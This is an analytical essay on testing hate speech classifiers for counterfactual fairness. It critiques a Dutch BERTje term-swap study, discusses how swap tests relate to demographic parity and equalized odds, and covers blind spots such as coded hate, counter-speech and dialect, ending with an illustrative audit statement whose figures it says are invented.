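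Another rule downgrades stereotyping and "partisan hostility" towards demographic or migrant groups to merely offensive, unless the post incites violence, calls the group subhuman or uses severe racial slurs. In training, this rule removed 14 false positives about the eight groups, more than any other rule, but the model was right on only 30 of the 63 posts for which it cited the rule. The official policy defines demeaning people for their immigrant status as hate speech, so the rule comes close to rewriting the policy. A company can at least read the rule and delete it before using the playbook, which is harder to do with a bias in a classifier's embeddings.

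## A complete case in Dutch hate speech detection

Bauer and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a Dutch classifier in 2025. They listed group terms, swapped them in real posts, retrained the classifier on the swapped posts and tested it on templates. Retraining made the classifier more consistent on average but less consistent on toxic sentences. Some of the paper's statements don't match its tables.

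The classifier was a version of BERTje, a Dutch language model similar to BERT. It sorts posts into four classes: appropriate, inappropriate, offensive and violent. The posts came from IMSyPP, a European Commission-funded project on online hate, which collected comments from Dutch social media and forums between January 2018 and October 2020. The collection has 25,720 posts for training and 2,858 for evaluation.

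### The list of Dutch group terms

A translated English list would have left out Moroccans, as well as words with no close English counterpart, such as "mocro" (slang for a Moroccan) and "allochtoon" (a person of foreign descent).

Grammar was also a problem. English uses "Dutch" in both "Dutch people" and "the Dutch", but Dutch uses the noun "Nederlander" for a person and the adjective "Nederlands". The team therefore listed nouns and adjectives separately, which gave 85 word forms. Of these, 40 concern nationality, origin or migration, 12 ideology, eight gender, eight sexuality, seven age, six religion and four skin colour.

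To keep the list simple, Bauer and colleagues left out plural nouns and included only one form of each adjective, such as "Marokkaans" but not "Marokkaanse". This is a serious omission because attacks on groups often use the plural. In Dutch, their own example, "All Moroccans are troublemakers", would contain "Marokkanen", which is not on the list. They found a listed term in 2,649 posts, and including plurals would probably have raised that number.

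### Four ways of swapping the terms

The team altered the 2,649 posts in four ways and retrained the classifier separately on each set. In this augmentation, the swapped posts kept the labels of their originals.

| Method (the paper's abbreviation) | How it chose the new term | Swapped posts |
|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting (LLMdef) | A language model found the group term and chose a replacement itself | 15,175 |
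| Rewriting from the list (LLMlist) | A language model chose from the 85 listed forms | 21,562 |
| Likelihood filter (SLL) | A program tried every listed form and kept versions at least as probable as the original | 49,104 |
| Dictionary (MGS) | A program replaced nouns with nouns and adjectives with adjectives from the same category | 20,393 |

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues devised the likelihood filter for English and used it to choose pairs for a CLP penalty.

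Each method made its own kinds of mistakes. The likelihood filter often broke Dutch grammar. Most Dutch adjectives take an *-e* before a plural noun, as in "jonge mensen" (young people), but "volwassen" (adult) never does. When the program replaced "volwassen" in "volwassen mensen" with the listed form "jong", it produced the ungrammatical "jong mensen". The filter also put the adjective "Turks" where the sentence needed the noun "Turk", and turned "coming out as a woman" into "coming out as young".

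The dictionary handled grammar better but failed on words that can be either a noun or an adjective. In a post about picking up Chinese food, it replaced "Chinees" with "Turk", which means a Turkish person. It also changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina". The paper gives "speak Belgian" as the correct version, but Belgian isn't a language either.

The language model avoided some of these errors. For example, it could write "a black person" where the simpler methods produced "een zwart" ("a black"). But when it had to use the list, it treated the idiom "iemand zwart maken" (to discredit someone, literally "to make someone black") as a reference to skin colour and wrote "iemand wit maken", which makes no sense. When it could rewrite freely, it treated a football club's colours (red, black and green) as groups of people and replaced them with "student, teacher and principal".

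Bauer and colleagues give examples of these errors but no counts, so it is unclear how much of the training data the errors affected. The methods also changed the mix of groups in the training data. Gender terms fell from about 39% of the group terms in the original posts to 9% in the dictionary's swaps, while nationality terms rose from 19% to 73%. This happened because "woman" had just two possible replacements, while a nationality had many.

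### Reading the results

For the test, the team took Dixon and colleagues' English templates of at most four words and translated them into Dutch. After removing duplicates, they had 17 toxic templates, such as "destroy [group]", and 17 harmless ones, such as "hug [group]". Filling each with all 85 forms gave 2,890 sentences. The first three columns of figures are CTF gaps and the last two are group fairness measures. Lower is better in all five.

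| Classifier | Toxic templates | Harmless templates | Average | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Free rewriting | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Rewriting from the list | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

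These gaps are probably the shares of pairs that received different verdicts. The 85 versions of one template form 3,570 pairs. If a classifier flagged 20 of the 85 versions of every harmless template, 1,300 pairs per template would differ, giving a gap of 0.36. If it flagged only one of the 1,445 harmless sentences, the gap would be 0.001. The original classifier's verdicts on harmless sentences therefore depended heavily on the group term, but hardly at all after retraining with the likelihood filter.

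On toxic templates, however, the gap rose from 0.11 to about 0.20. A classifier would have a gap of 0.11 if it missed five of the 85 versions of every template, and about 0.20 if it missed nine or ten. The average gap still improved, from 0.24 to 0.10, because the harmless gap fell by much more than the toxic gap rose. The average alone doesn't show that the best of the four retrained classifiers became less consistent on attacks.

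A gap of 0.20 could also mean that the classifier caught only nine or ten versions of each toxic template and missed the rest. The paper reports accuracy on real posts but not on the templates, so the reader can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

#### What the group fairness figures compare

Each of these figures is normally the largest difference between any two groups. For equalized odds, it is the larger of two such differences, one on toxic sentences and one on harmless sentences. Both figures improved with every method, and improved most with the likelihood filter.

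However, the "groups" here appear to be the seven categories, such as nationality and religion. "Marokkaan" and "Nederlander" both count as nationality, so these figures can't show the unfairness in the paper's opening example. A classifier could flag every attack on the Dutch and none on Moroccans, and the nationality average wouldn't show the difference.

For all four retrained classifiers, the equalized odds difference is about twice the demographic parity difference. If the team calculated both on the templates, half of which are toxic, the classifiers' results differed between categories almost entirely on toxic sentences. The largest gap between categories in the share of toxic sentences caught would then be 11 percentage points for the likelihood filter. For the original classifier, the two published figures imply a gap of at least 23 points.

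The categories thus became more equal on toxic sentences while individual terms became less equal. This can happen if the original classifier's errors were concentrated in one category and the retrained classifier's errors are spread across all of them. The CTF gaps for each category fit that explanation.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

The table shows the CTF gap on toxic templates by category.

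| Category | Original | Free rewriting | Rewriting from the list | Likelihood filter | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Skin colour | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Nationality | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Ideology | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Age | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gender | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
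| Sexuality | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

All four retrained classifiers did better than the original for skin colour and slightly or clearly worse for age, although the paper's text says they matched the original only for age and did worse in every other category. The skin colour result is weak evidence of a real improvement because it rests on four words, two of which mean "white".

The likelihood filter gave better group fairness than the language model's swaps, but the dictionary had the worst group fairness of the four. The text also wrongly groups the dictionary with the likelihood filter as fairer than the language model's swaps.

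A third discrepancy concerns accuracy on real posts. The paper reports an F1 of 0.79 for the likelihood filter and the dictionary but only 0.61 for the two language model methods, and suggests that the language model's swaps added noise. But the F1 scores for each of the four classes are nearly the same for all the methods. Their unweighted averages, including the original classifier's, are between 0.61 and 0.63, so the language model methods have almost no disadvantage when compared on the same measure. The 0.61 appears to be an unweighted average, and the 0.79 an average that gives more weight to common classes.

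### Why consistency fell on toxic sentences

Bauer and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and suggest that unrealistic swaps added noise to the training data. Wrong labels are a more plausible kind of noise than bad grammar, since a post that is offensive about one group may be merely odd about another and still keep the label "offensive". If bad grammar were the main problem, the likelihood filter should have done worst, because by their account it produced the least grammatical sentences, but it had the smallest toxic gap of the four methods.

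The scoring model was also a poor choice. The likelihood filter used GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English text, and the published version of the paper describes it as "not optimally suited" to Dutch. Several forms on the list, such as "man", "student" and "feminist", are also English words, so GPT-2 may have given them high probabilities for reasons unrelated to the Dutch sentence. This could explain some strange swaps but not the larger toxic gap, which also appeared with the three methods that did not use GPT-2.

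A simpler explanation is that the retrained classifiers flagged less of everything. Dividing a class's recall (the share of its posts that the classifier found) by its precision (the share of its uses of the label that were right) gives the ratio of posts given the label to posts that deserved it. On real posts, the original classifier labeled 44% more posts "offensive" than deserved it, and the retrained ones only 1% to 7% more. A classifier that flags too readily will catch nearly every toxic template, whichever group it names, but will also flag harmless sentences about some groups. If it flags less, it will clear the harmless sentences but start to miss some of the toxic ones. The results show this pattern, and a higher threshold for flagging might have produced much of it without any swapped posts.

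How the team merged four classes into two may have added to the effect. They counted "appropriate" and "inappropriate" as harmless, and "offensive" and "violent" as toxic. *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues, 2021) used the same four classes on Slovenian tweets but grouped "inappropriate" with "offensive" and "violent" as unacceptable. Its "inappropriate" class covers obscene or vulgar posts that are not directed at any person or group. Under that definition, the Dutch team's grouping is better for hate speech, while the Slovenian one is closer to toxicity.

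The choice matters because the retrained classifiers used "inappropriate" about 2 to 2.5 times as often as the original. If a classifier labelled "destroy [group]" as offensive for one group and inappropriate for another, the Dutch grouping would count the pair as inconsistent, but the Slovenian grouping would not.

The templates are another possible cause. They come from English phrases of at most four words, while the training posts averaged roughly 26 to 40 words. A classifier trained on long posts may have little basis for judging a two-word command. Retraining on long posts could have made it treat short texts as appropriate by default, which would raise its accuracy on the harmless templates and lower it on the toxic ones.

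All 85 forms also went into every template, although a blank that suits the noun "Marokkaan" seldom suits the adjective "Marokkaans". Both forms name the same group, so any difference in how the classifier treats them partly measures its reaction to grammar. Words with other meanings cause a similar problem. "Wit" can simply mean the colour white, and "links" can mean "on the left" as well as "left-wing".

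### Grammar in other languages

Templates are unusually easy to write in English because a group term keeps the same form almost anywhere in a sentence. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended HateCheck to ten more languages, and some of them needed separate blanks for gender, number and case. In German, for example, "the Jew" is "der Jude" as the subject of a sentence but "den Juden" as its direct object, so the same blank can't be used for both.

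Some projects avoid the problem by narrowing the test. *XTREME-R* (2021) describes translating a set of templates into 49 languages. The translators wrote additional templates where one wording did not suit every term, but the team used only male names in three of the six tests to limit the work. That restriction would not work in a test of whether a classifier protects women and men equally.

Translation can also remove the difference that the test is meant to measure. In *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in European languages, automatic translation turned both "he said" and "she said" into the Italian "disse", which leaves out the pronoun. Expert translators restored the pronoun. Otherwise the two sentences would have been identical, and the measured gap between them would have been zero however biased the model was.

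### What a rerun should change

Some improvements need no new training. Anyone with the classifiers' original outputs could report error rates for each term on toxic and harmless templates, recalculate the gaps with "inappropriate" counted as toxic, and compare Moroccans with the Dutch directly. With scores as well as labels, they could also adjust each classifier's threshold until all five flagged the same share of harmless posts. If the toxic gap then shrank to its original size, it probably grew because the classifiers had changed how readily they flag posts.

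The test sentences need replacing. The Dutch part of *Multilingual HateCheck* is a good starting point because a native speaker wrote it and its group terms are plurals, such as "vrouwen" (women) and "immigranten" (immigrants). Its seven groups include neither Moroccans nor any majority group, but Röttger and colleagues designed the templates so that others could add groups. The labels also need checking, since at least two of the three annotators disagreed with the expert's label on 9.6% of the Dutch sentences. Röttger and colleagues attribute most disagreements across the ten languages to annotators who did not follow the guidelines.

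A Dutch team that needs new templates could follow the procedure in *SEAHateCheck* (2026). For Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, *SEAHateCheck* first translated one template for each of 22 kinds of test and reviewed them with sociolinguistic experts from each country. Human translators, assisted by language models, later translated most of the 655 templates. The Dutch team could use the first stage to find templates that need separate versions for nouns and adjectives.

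The four new classifiers received extra training as well as swapped posts, and Bauer and colleagues did not test how the amount of added data affected the results. A fifth classifier, retrained on the same number of unswapped copies, would serve as a control and show how much of the change came from the swaps. Each version should also be trained several times, because differences such as 0.13 versus 0.14 may be due to chance, especially with only 17 templates of each kind.

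Rerunning the comparison would also require identifying the models used. The paper does not name the language model that wrote the swaps, and it credits the original classifier to a 2019 publication, although some of the posts date from 2020. That classifier is probably the one in *Hate Speech Classifier for Social Media Content in Dutch*, which has the same four classes and is based on BERTje. Its developers trained it on 20,000 posts and tested it on 2,000, numbers that do not match the paper's collection. Anyone repeating the comparison should check that the original classifier was not trained on any of the evaluation posts.

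## What a pass shows and what it leaves untested

A classifier that never flags anything passes the same-structure test on every pair. So does a classifier that is wrong about every sentence, as long as it makes the same mistake for each group. For example, it could flag "hug [group]" but not "destroy [group]" for every group and still have a CTF gap of zero.

A weak classifier can also have a low verdict-change rate because it misses most attacks. If it catches only 7% of the attacks on each of two groups, its verdicts can differ on at most 14% of the hateful pairs, even if it never catches the same attack on both. A low verdict-change rate on attacks therefore means little without the miss rate.

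The definition for persons is just as easy to satisfy. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair, since the odds are the same for every group. A classifier that flipped a coin for each sentence would fail the same-structure test, because the two verdicts in a pair would differ half the time, but one that gave every text a score of 0.5 would pass.

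### Consistent on pairs, uneven on posts

Bauer and colleagues define counterfactual fairness correctly in words, but the formula they give, Pr(Ŷ | *A* = *a₁*) = Pr(Ŷ | *A* = *a₂*), defines demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates across groups.

Suppose 1,000 posts name one group and 1,000 name another, and 30% of the first set and 5% of the second are hateful. A perfect classifier flags 300 posts in the first set and 50 in the second, so it violates the formula by 25 percentage points. It can still pass every swap if the two sentences in each pair deserve the same label. To satisfy the formula, it would have to make at least 250 mistakes, by missing hateful posts in the first set, flagging harmless posts in the second, or both.

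The formula can also hold when the swap test fails. A classifier could flag "destroy Moroccans" and "hug the Dutch" but clear "hug Moroccans" and "destroy the Dutch". It would then flag half of the sentences about each group, but swapping the group would change every verdict.

In a template test like the one Bauer and colleagues ran, every group term fills the same templates, so a classifier that passes every swap must show parity, flagging the same number of sentences for each group. A classifier can also show parity and still fail some swaps, whether the test uses templates or real posts. On real posts, it can also pass every swap without showing parity.

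The swap test and equality of odds, which compares error rates, can also give different results. Garg and colleagues argue that this can happen when people mention groups in entirely different contexts, as in the earlier example where every comment about Christians concerned holidays and every comment about Muslims concerned air travel.

Real contexts overlap more than this, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that people mention groups in particular contexts that reflect social stereotypes. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, measured the consequences on comments about women and men from the Civil Comments platform. They trained BERT in several ways to detect toxicity, then compared the flagging rates for women and men, both on the original comments and on versions with the gender words swapped. The table gives the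 rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points.

| Training | Original comments | Swapped comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | +0.89 |
| Augmentation with swapped comments | −3.02 | +0.25 |
| Undersampling | −1.54 | +1.67 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | −1.90 | +0.11 |

The two measures give opposite results for which sex the ordinary classifier treats more strictly. It flagged real comments about women less often than those about men, but rewriting a comment to be about a woman made it slightly more likely to be flagged. Different rates of toxicity in comments about women and men cannot fully explain this, because the same pattern appeared among toxic comments alone, where the differences were −2.77 and +2.33 points respectively.

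Augmentation reduced the difference on swapped comments but slightly increased the other difference. Undersampling, which removes training comments to balance the groups, did the reverse. Only combining the two methods reduced both differences. A developer who trains on swapped sentences and reports only the swap test has therefore chosen the measure most likely to show an improvement.

### The dispute over demographic parity

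Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two standards are nearly equivalent even for decisions about people.

The first half derives parity from counterfactual fairness. It assumes that the background variables, such as a student's knowledge, are independent of the protected attribute. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, changing a person's attribute does not change the probabilities of the possible predictions. Averaging these probabilities over everyone in a group gives the group's distribution of predictions, which is the same for every group because the background variables have the same distribution in each. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions under which parity follows, including that a person's record and attribute together determine the background variables exactly.

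The second half starts from any predictor that satisfies parity:

1. Treat the predictor's output as an estimate of the background variable. Parity makes this output independent of the attribute, as the assumption requires.
2. Define a new predictor that repeats the estimate and ignores the attribute.
3. Changing the attribute now changes nothing, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva, who helped write the original definition, accepts the first half in a special case and rejects the second. In an exam version of his counterexample, a board grades candidates by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the grades have the same distribution in each, so parity holds. Counterfactual fairness also requires that each candidate would have received the same grade had they belonged to the other group.

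Whether that is true depends on ρ, the correlation between a candidate's actual standing and the standing they would have had in the other group. If ρ is 1, everyone keeps the same grade. If ρ is 0.5, candidates one standard deviation above their own group's average would on average have been half a standard deviation above the other group's, with wide variation between individuals. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody can take the exam as a member of both groups.

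The two sides also differ over who may choose the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier proof that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the model, but their own theorem lets the analyst build a model around the predictor. Silva rightly objects that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. If the analyst can invent the model afterwards, every predictor with parity counts as counterfactually fair, and the label does not show how the same people would have fared in another group.

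*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) connects the two standards under narrower conditions. Under those conditions, counterfactual fairness reduces to parity among people with the same value of an inferred background variable, rather than across whole groups.

### Whether the dispute carries over to swapped words

Silva's counterexample depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe. With text, a tester can write the sentence with the group changed and run the classifier on it, so they do not need parity as a substitute for comparing the two verdicts.

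The first half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument fails on real posts for a different reason. In a swap test, the rest of the sentence serves as the background variable, and it is not independent of the group. In the example above, the rest of the sentence is an attack in 30% of posts about one group and 5% of posts about the other.

*CAFP* (2026) illustrates the same condition. Its method averages a model's predictions over both values of a protected attribute. For text, this would mean averaging the scores of all swapped versions of a post, so every version gets the same score. The method guarantees exact parity if the two groups are equally large and the attribute is independent of everything else in the data. Templates meet both conditions by design, but real posts rarely do.

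One result about text seems to contradict this. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, prove that a classifier whose predictions never change with some attribute of a text must satisfy either demographic parity or equality of odds, depending on how the data arose. It must satisfy parity if the text determines the label, as when raters read a post and then judge it, and the posts have not been selected by attribute and label. Yet the perfect classifier in the example passes every swap and does not have parity.

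The theorem doesn't apply to that example, for two reasons. First, the theorem's altered text is what people would have written if the attribute had been different, so other words may change too, whereas a swap changes only the group named and leaves an attack in place. Second, the theorem assumes that the attribute and the rest of the text have no common cause. In hate speech they do, because a writer's hostility affects both which group a post names and what it says about that group.

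Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend these results to decisions about people. They show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity when the attribute distorts the recorded labels, for example because the police record more of one group's crimes. It is equivalent to equality of odds when a person's inclusion in the data depends on their attribute and true outcome. Both equivalences also assume that the protected attribute has no common cause with the other data.

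### A theorem and an experiment on photographs

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested the connection where that assumption is likely to fail. They used an image-editing model to alter photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, changing features such as the beard, jawline and hairline so that each person appeared to be of the other sex. Five annotators checked the edits, and the team kept 230. The classifier had to decide whether the person had blond hair.

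After ordinary training, the classifier gave different answers for 10.3% of the pairs. Adding a penalty, similar to CLP, on differences between its outputs for paired images reduced this to 2.5%. But the equality-of-odds gap between the sexes rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which is correlated with sex in the photographs. The edits were meant to leave hair length alone because sex does not cause it in the way it causes a beard. When they edited only hair length, the classifier trained on pairs changed its answer 20.4% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the ordinary classifier, apparently because it had learned to ignore one shortcut by relying more on another.

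Their theorem limits how large the gap between groups can be in a counterfactually fair classifier:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=1, Y=y)| \le \sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y=y)\, \max_{X_G,\,X_G'} d(X_G, X_G')$$

$$d(X_G, X_G') = |P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G')|$$

- *A* is the person's sex, *Y* the true answer and Ŷ the classifier's answer. The values *y* and *y'* are possible answers.
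- *X<sub>Y</sub>* is the part of the image that shows the true answer, here the colour of the hair.
- *X<sub>G</sub>* and *X<sub>G</sub>'* are two versions of the part that shows a third attribute, here the length of the hair.
- *d* is how much the probability of answer *y'* changes when only that third attribute changes.

The left side is the gap between the sexes among people with the same true answer. The right side is the largest effect that hair length can have on the classifier's answer, averaged over hair colours. If the classifier ignores hair length, the right side is zero, so the gap must be zero too. If it relies on hair length, the theorem allows a gap but does not prove one exists.

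The theorem assumes that the classifier is exactly counterfactually fair and that sex is related to the third attribute without causing it. It also assumes that sex is unrelated to the true answer, which may not be true in real photo collections.

To remedy this, the team trained another classifier to imitate the ordinary one's output, averaged over both photographs in each pair. The gap between the sexes fell to 13.2 points, and the new classifier gave different answers for 4.4% of the pairs. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

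In text, words such as "mosque" and "temple" resemble hair length because they are associated with a group and a simple swap leaves them in place. The theorem does not apply to real posts, where the group named is related to whether the post is hateful, but similar failures occur. In the 2018 experiment by Garg and colleagues, blindness closed the CTF gap on listed terms but widened the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments caught.

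Chen and colleagues studied a model that guesses a person's occupation from a biography by adding up a weight for each word. When they set the weights of all the gender words to zero, the model gave the same output for a biography and its gender-swapped copy. But for most of the 28 occupations, it was still right more often for one sex than for the other.

A tester can adapt the hair-length experiment by keeping the group term and changing a word associated with it, for example by comparing "The Muslims met at the mosque" with "The Muslims met at the library". If the mosque sentence scores much higher, the classifier is reacting to "mosque", which no swap of group terms would have revealed.

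### Hate that a swap cannot reach

A tester can swap the group only in posts that name one, so the test leaves out coded attacks such as the sentence about melanin that Hartmann and colleagues quote. A classifier can also pass while missing attacks that name a group but are too indirect for it to recognise, as long as it misses them for every group.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness in AutoMod, the chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch. The team sent AutoMod messages from four datasets, using private streams so that nobody else saw them. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages. It flagged about 7% of those in the two datasets of implicit hate, which works through stereotypes and insinuation.

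The team then took 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had missed and replaced the neutral group terms with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod flagged all 110. This swap test keeps the group the same and changes how much contempt the word expresses. If the team had instead swapped one neutral group term for another, AutoMod might have appeared perfectly consistent on these posts, because it could have missed both versions.

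Disguised spelling had the opposite effect. AutoMod caught all of a set of offensive phrases when they were spelled normally, but only 4% after some kinds of alteration.

AutoMod also seemed to evaluate each message separately. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful posts the team sent, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless posts. In a live chat, one person may name a group and the next may write only that "they" should disappear. The second message contains no group term to swap, and a filter that processes it alone cannot identify who "they" are.

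### Harmless speech that a swap cannot reach

Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense when the intent is clear. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. Twitch's AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These rates suggest that how people use a word has little effect on AutoMod's decisions, though they don't describe ordinary chat, because the team chose the phrases for their sensitivity.

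Reclaimed slurs exist only for some groups, so a swap test usually has to leave them out.

Quotation causes a similar problem in counter-speech, which is speech that answers hateful posts. A reply often has to repeat the claim it rejects, for example "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". A classifier that flags both this sentence and the version with "Muslims" in place of "Jews" treats the two groups the same, but it is wrong to flag either sentence.

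Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on expert-written replies to hateful statements. Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9%.

The researchers also asked the language models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. On replies to hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4's false positive rate was 15.8% where it got this distinction wrong and 4.5% where it got it right. Both systems are old, but the problem persists. In Wang and Song's 2026 tests, the model that was most consistent on hateful templates still flagged many sentences that quoted hate to condemn it.

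A suitable test pairs each attack with a reply that quotes it. The two should get different verdicts, unlike the sentences in a counterfactual pair.

### Who is speaking

The same slur can be abuse from one person and a self-description from another, as in the posts by lesbian women that Meta removed. If two such posts have the same wording, a classifier that receives only the text must give them the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. The swap test cannot reveal this error because it changes the group named in the sentence but never the author.

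Shukla and colleagues did not compare speakers from inside and outside a group. They suspect that doing so would not have changed their results, because AutoMod seemed to use so little context. If a system receives information about the author, the tester can keep the text the same and change the author's profile. That test would be closer to the original definition of counterfactual fairness, which concerns the person the decision is about.

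Dialect is also a feature of the author. A greeting in African-American English usually names no group, so the swap test skips it. A classifier could score it far higher than the same greeting in another dialect and still pass. Chen and colleagues' study of biographies gives an indirect reason for concern, because even after the gender words had lost all influence, the remaining words still affected the results for each sex. Testing for dialect requires pairs of messages with the same meaning in two dialects, preferably written by people who speak both.

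### Wording the result

An accurate claim about a pass names the version, terms and sentences tested, along with the label policy, measures and tolerances used. It also gives the error rates, because a classifier that flags nothing could also pass. A pass does not support the much broader claim that the classifier is fair, or even that it is counterfactually fair, since the full definition of counterfactual fairness covers changes that swapping a word does not make.

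Other tests have to accompany the result even if the classifier fails some of them. A failure on coded hate doesn't make the swap result false, but leaving it out would give readers the wrong impression of how well the classifier protects people. The following statement, with invented details and figures, shows what a tester could write after a pass:

> In November 2026, the audit team tested version 4.1 of the classifier on English text, at the website's threshold of 0.7. The team filled each of 300 hateful and 300 harmless templates with the same eight terms: women, men, Muslims, Christians, gay people, straight people, Black people and white people. The label policy was the website's hate speech rule of 1 September 2026, which protects all eight groups equally. Three raters labelled every sentence without seeing its other versions, and all eight versions of each template received the same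 label. The team set two limits before the test: the verdict could change with the group on at most 5% of the templates of each kind, and each group's excess error had to be within 3 percentage points of zero. The verdict changed on 2% of the hateful templates and 2% of the harmless ones, and both 95% intervals ended at 4.3%. All 16 intervals for excess error were within the limit after correction for multiple comparisons. Overall, the classifier missed 9% of the hateful sentences and flagged 4% of the harmless ones. It therefore passed for these terms, templates and limits, but the result does not cover other groups, other languages or later versions, and it does not show that error rates are equal on real posts. The team is publishing the results of other tests with this statement: error rates for each group on labelled posts from the website; changes in score when only an associated word,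 such as "mosque", changes; miss rates for coded attacks, disguised spellings and attacks that depend on an earlier message; false positive rates for reclaimed slurs and for replies that quote hate speech; and differences in verdict between messages with the same meaning in two dialects. The classifier receives no information about authors, so it cannot distinguish a slur used as abuse from the same words used by a member of the group about themselves.
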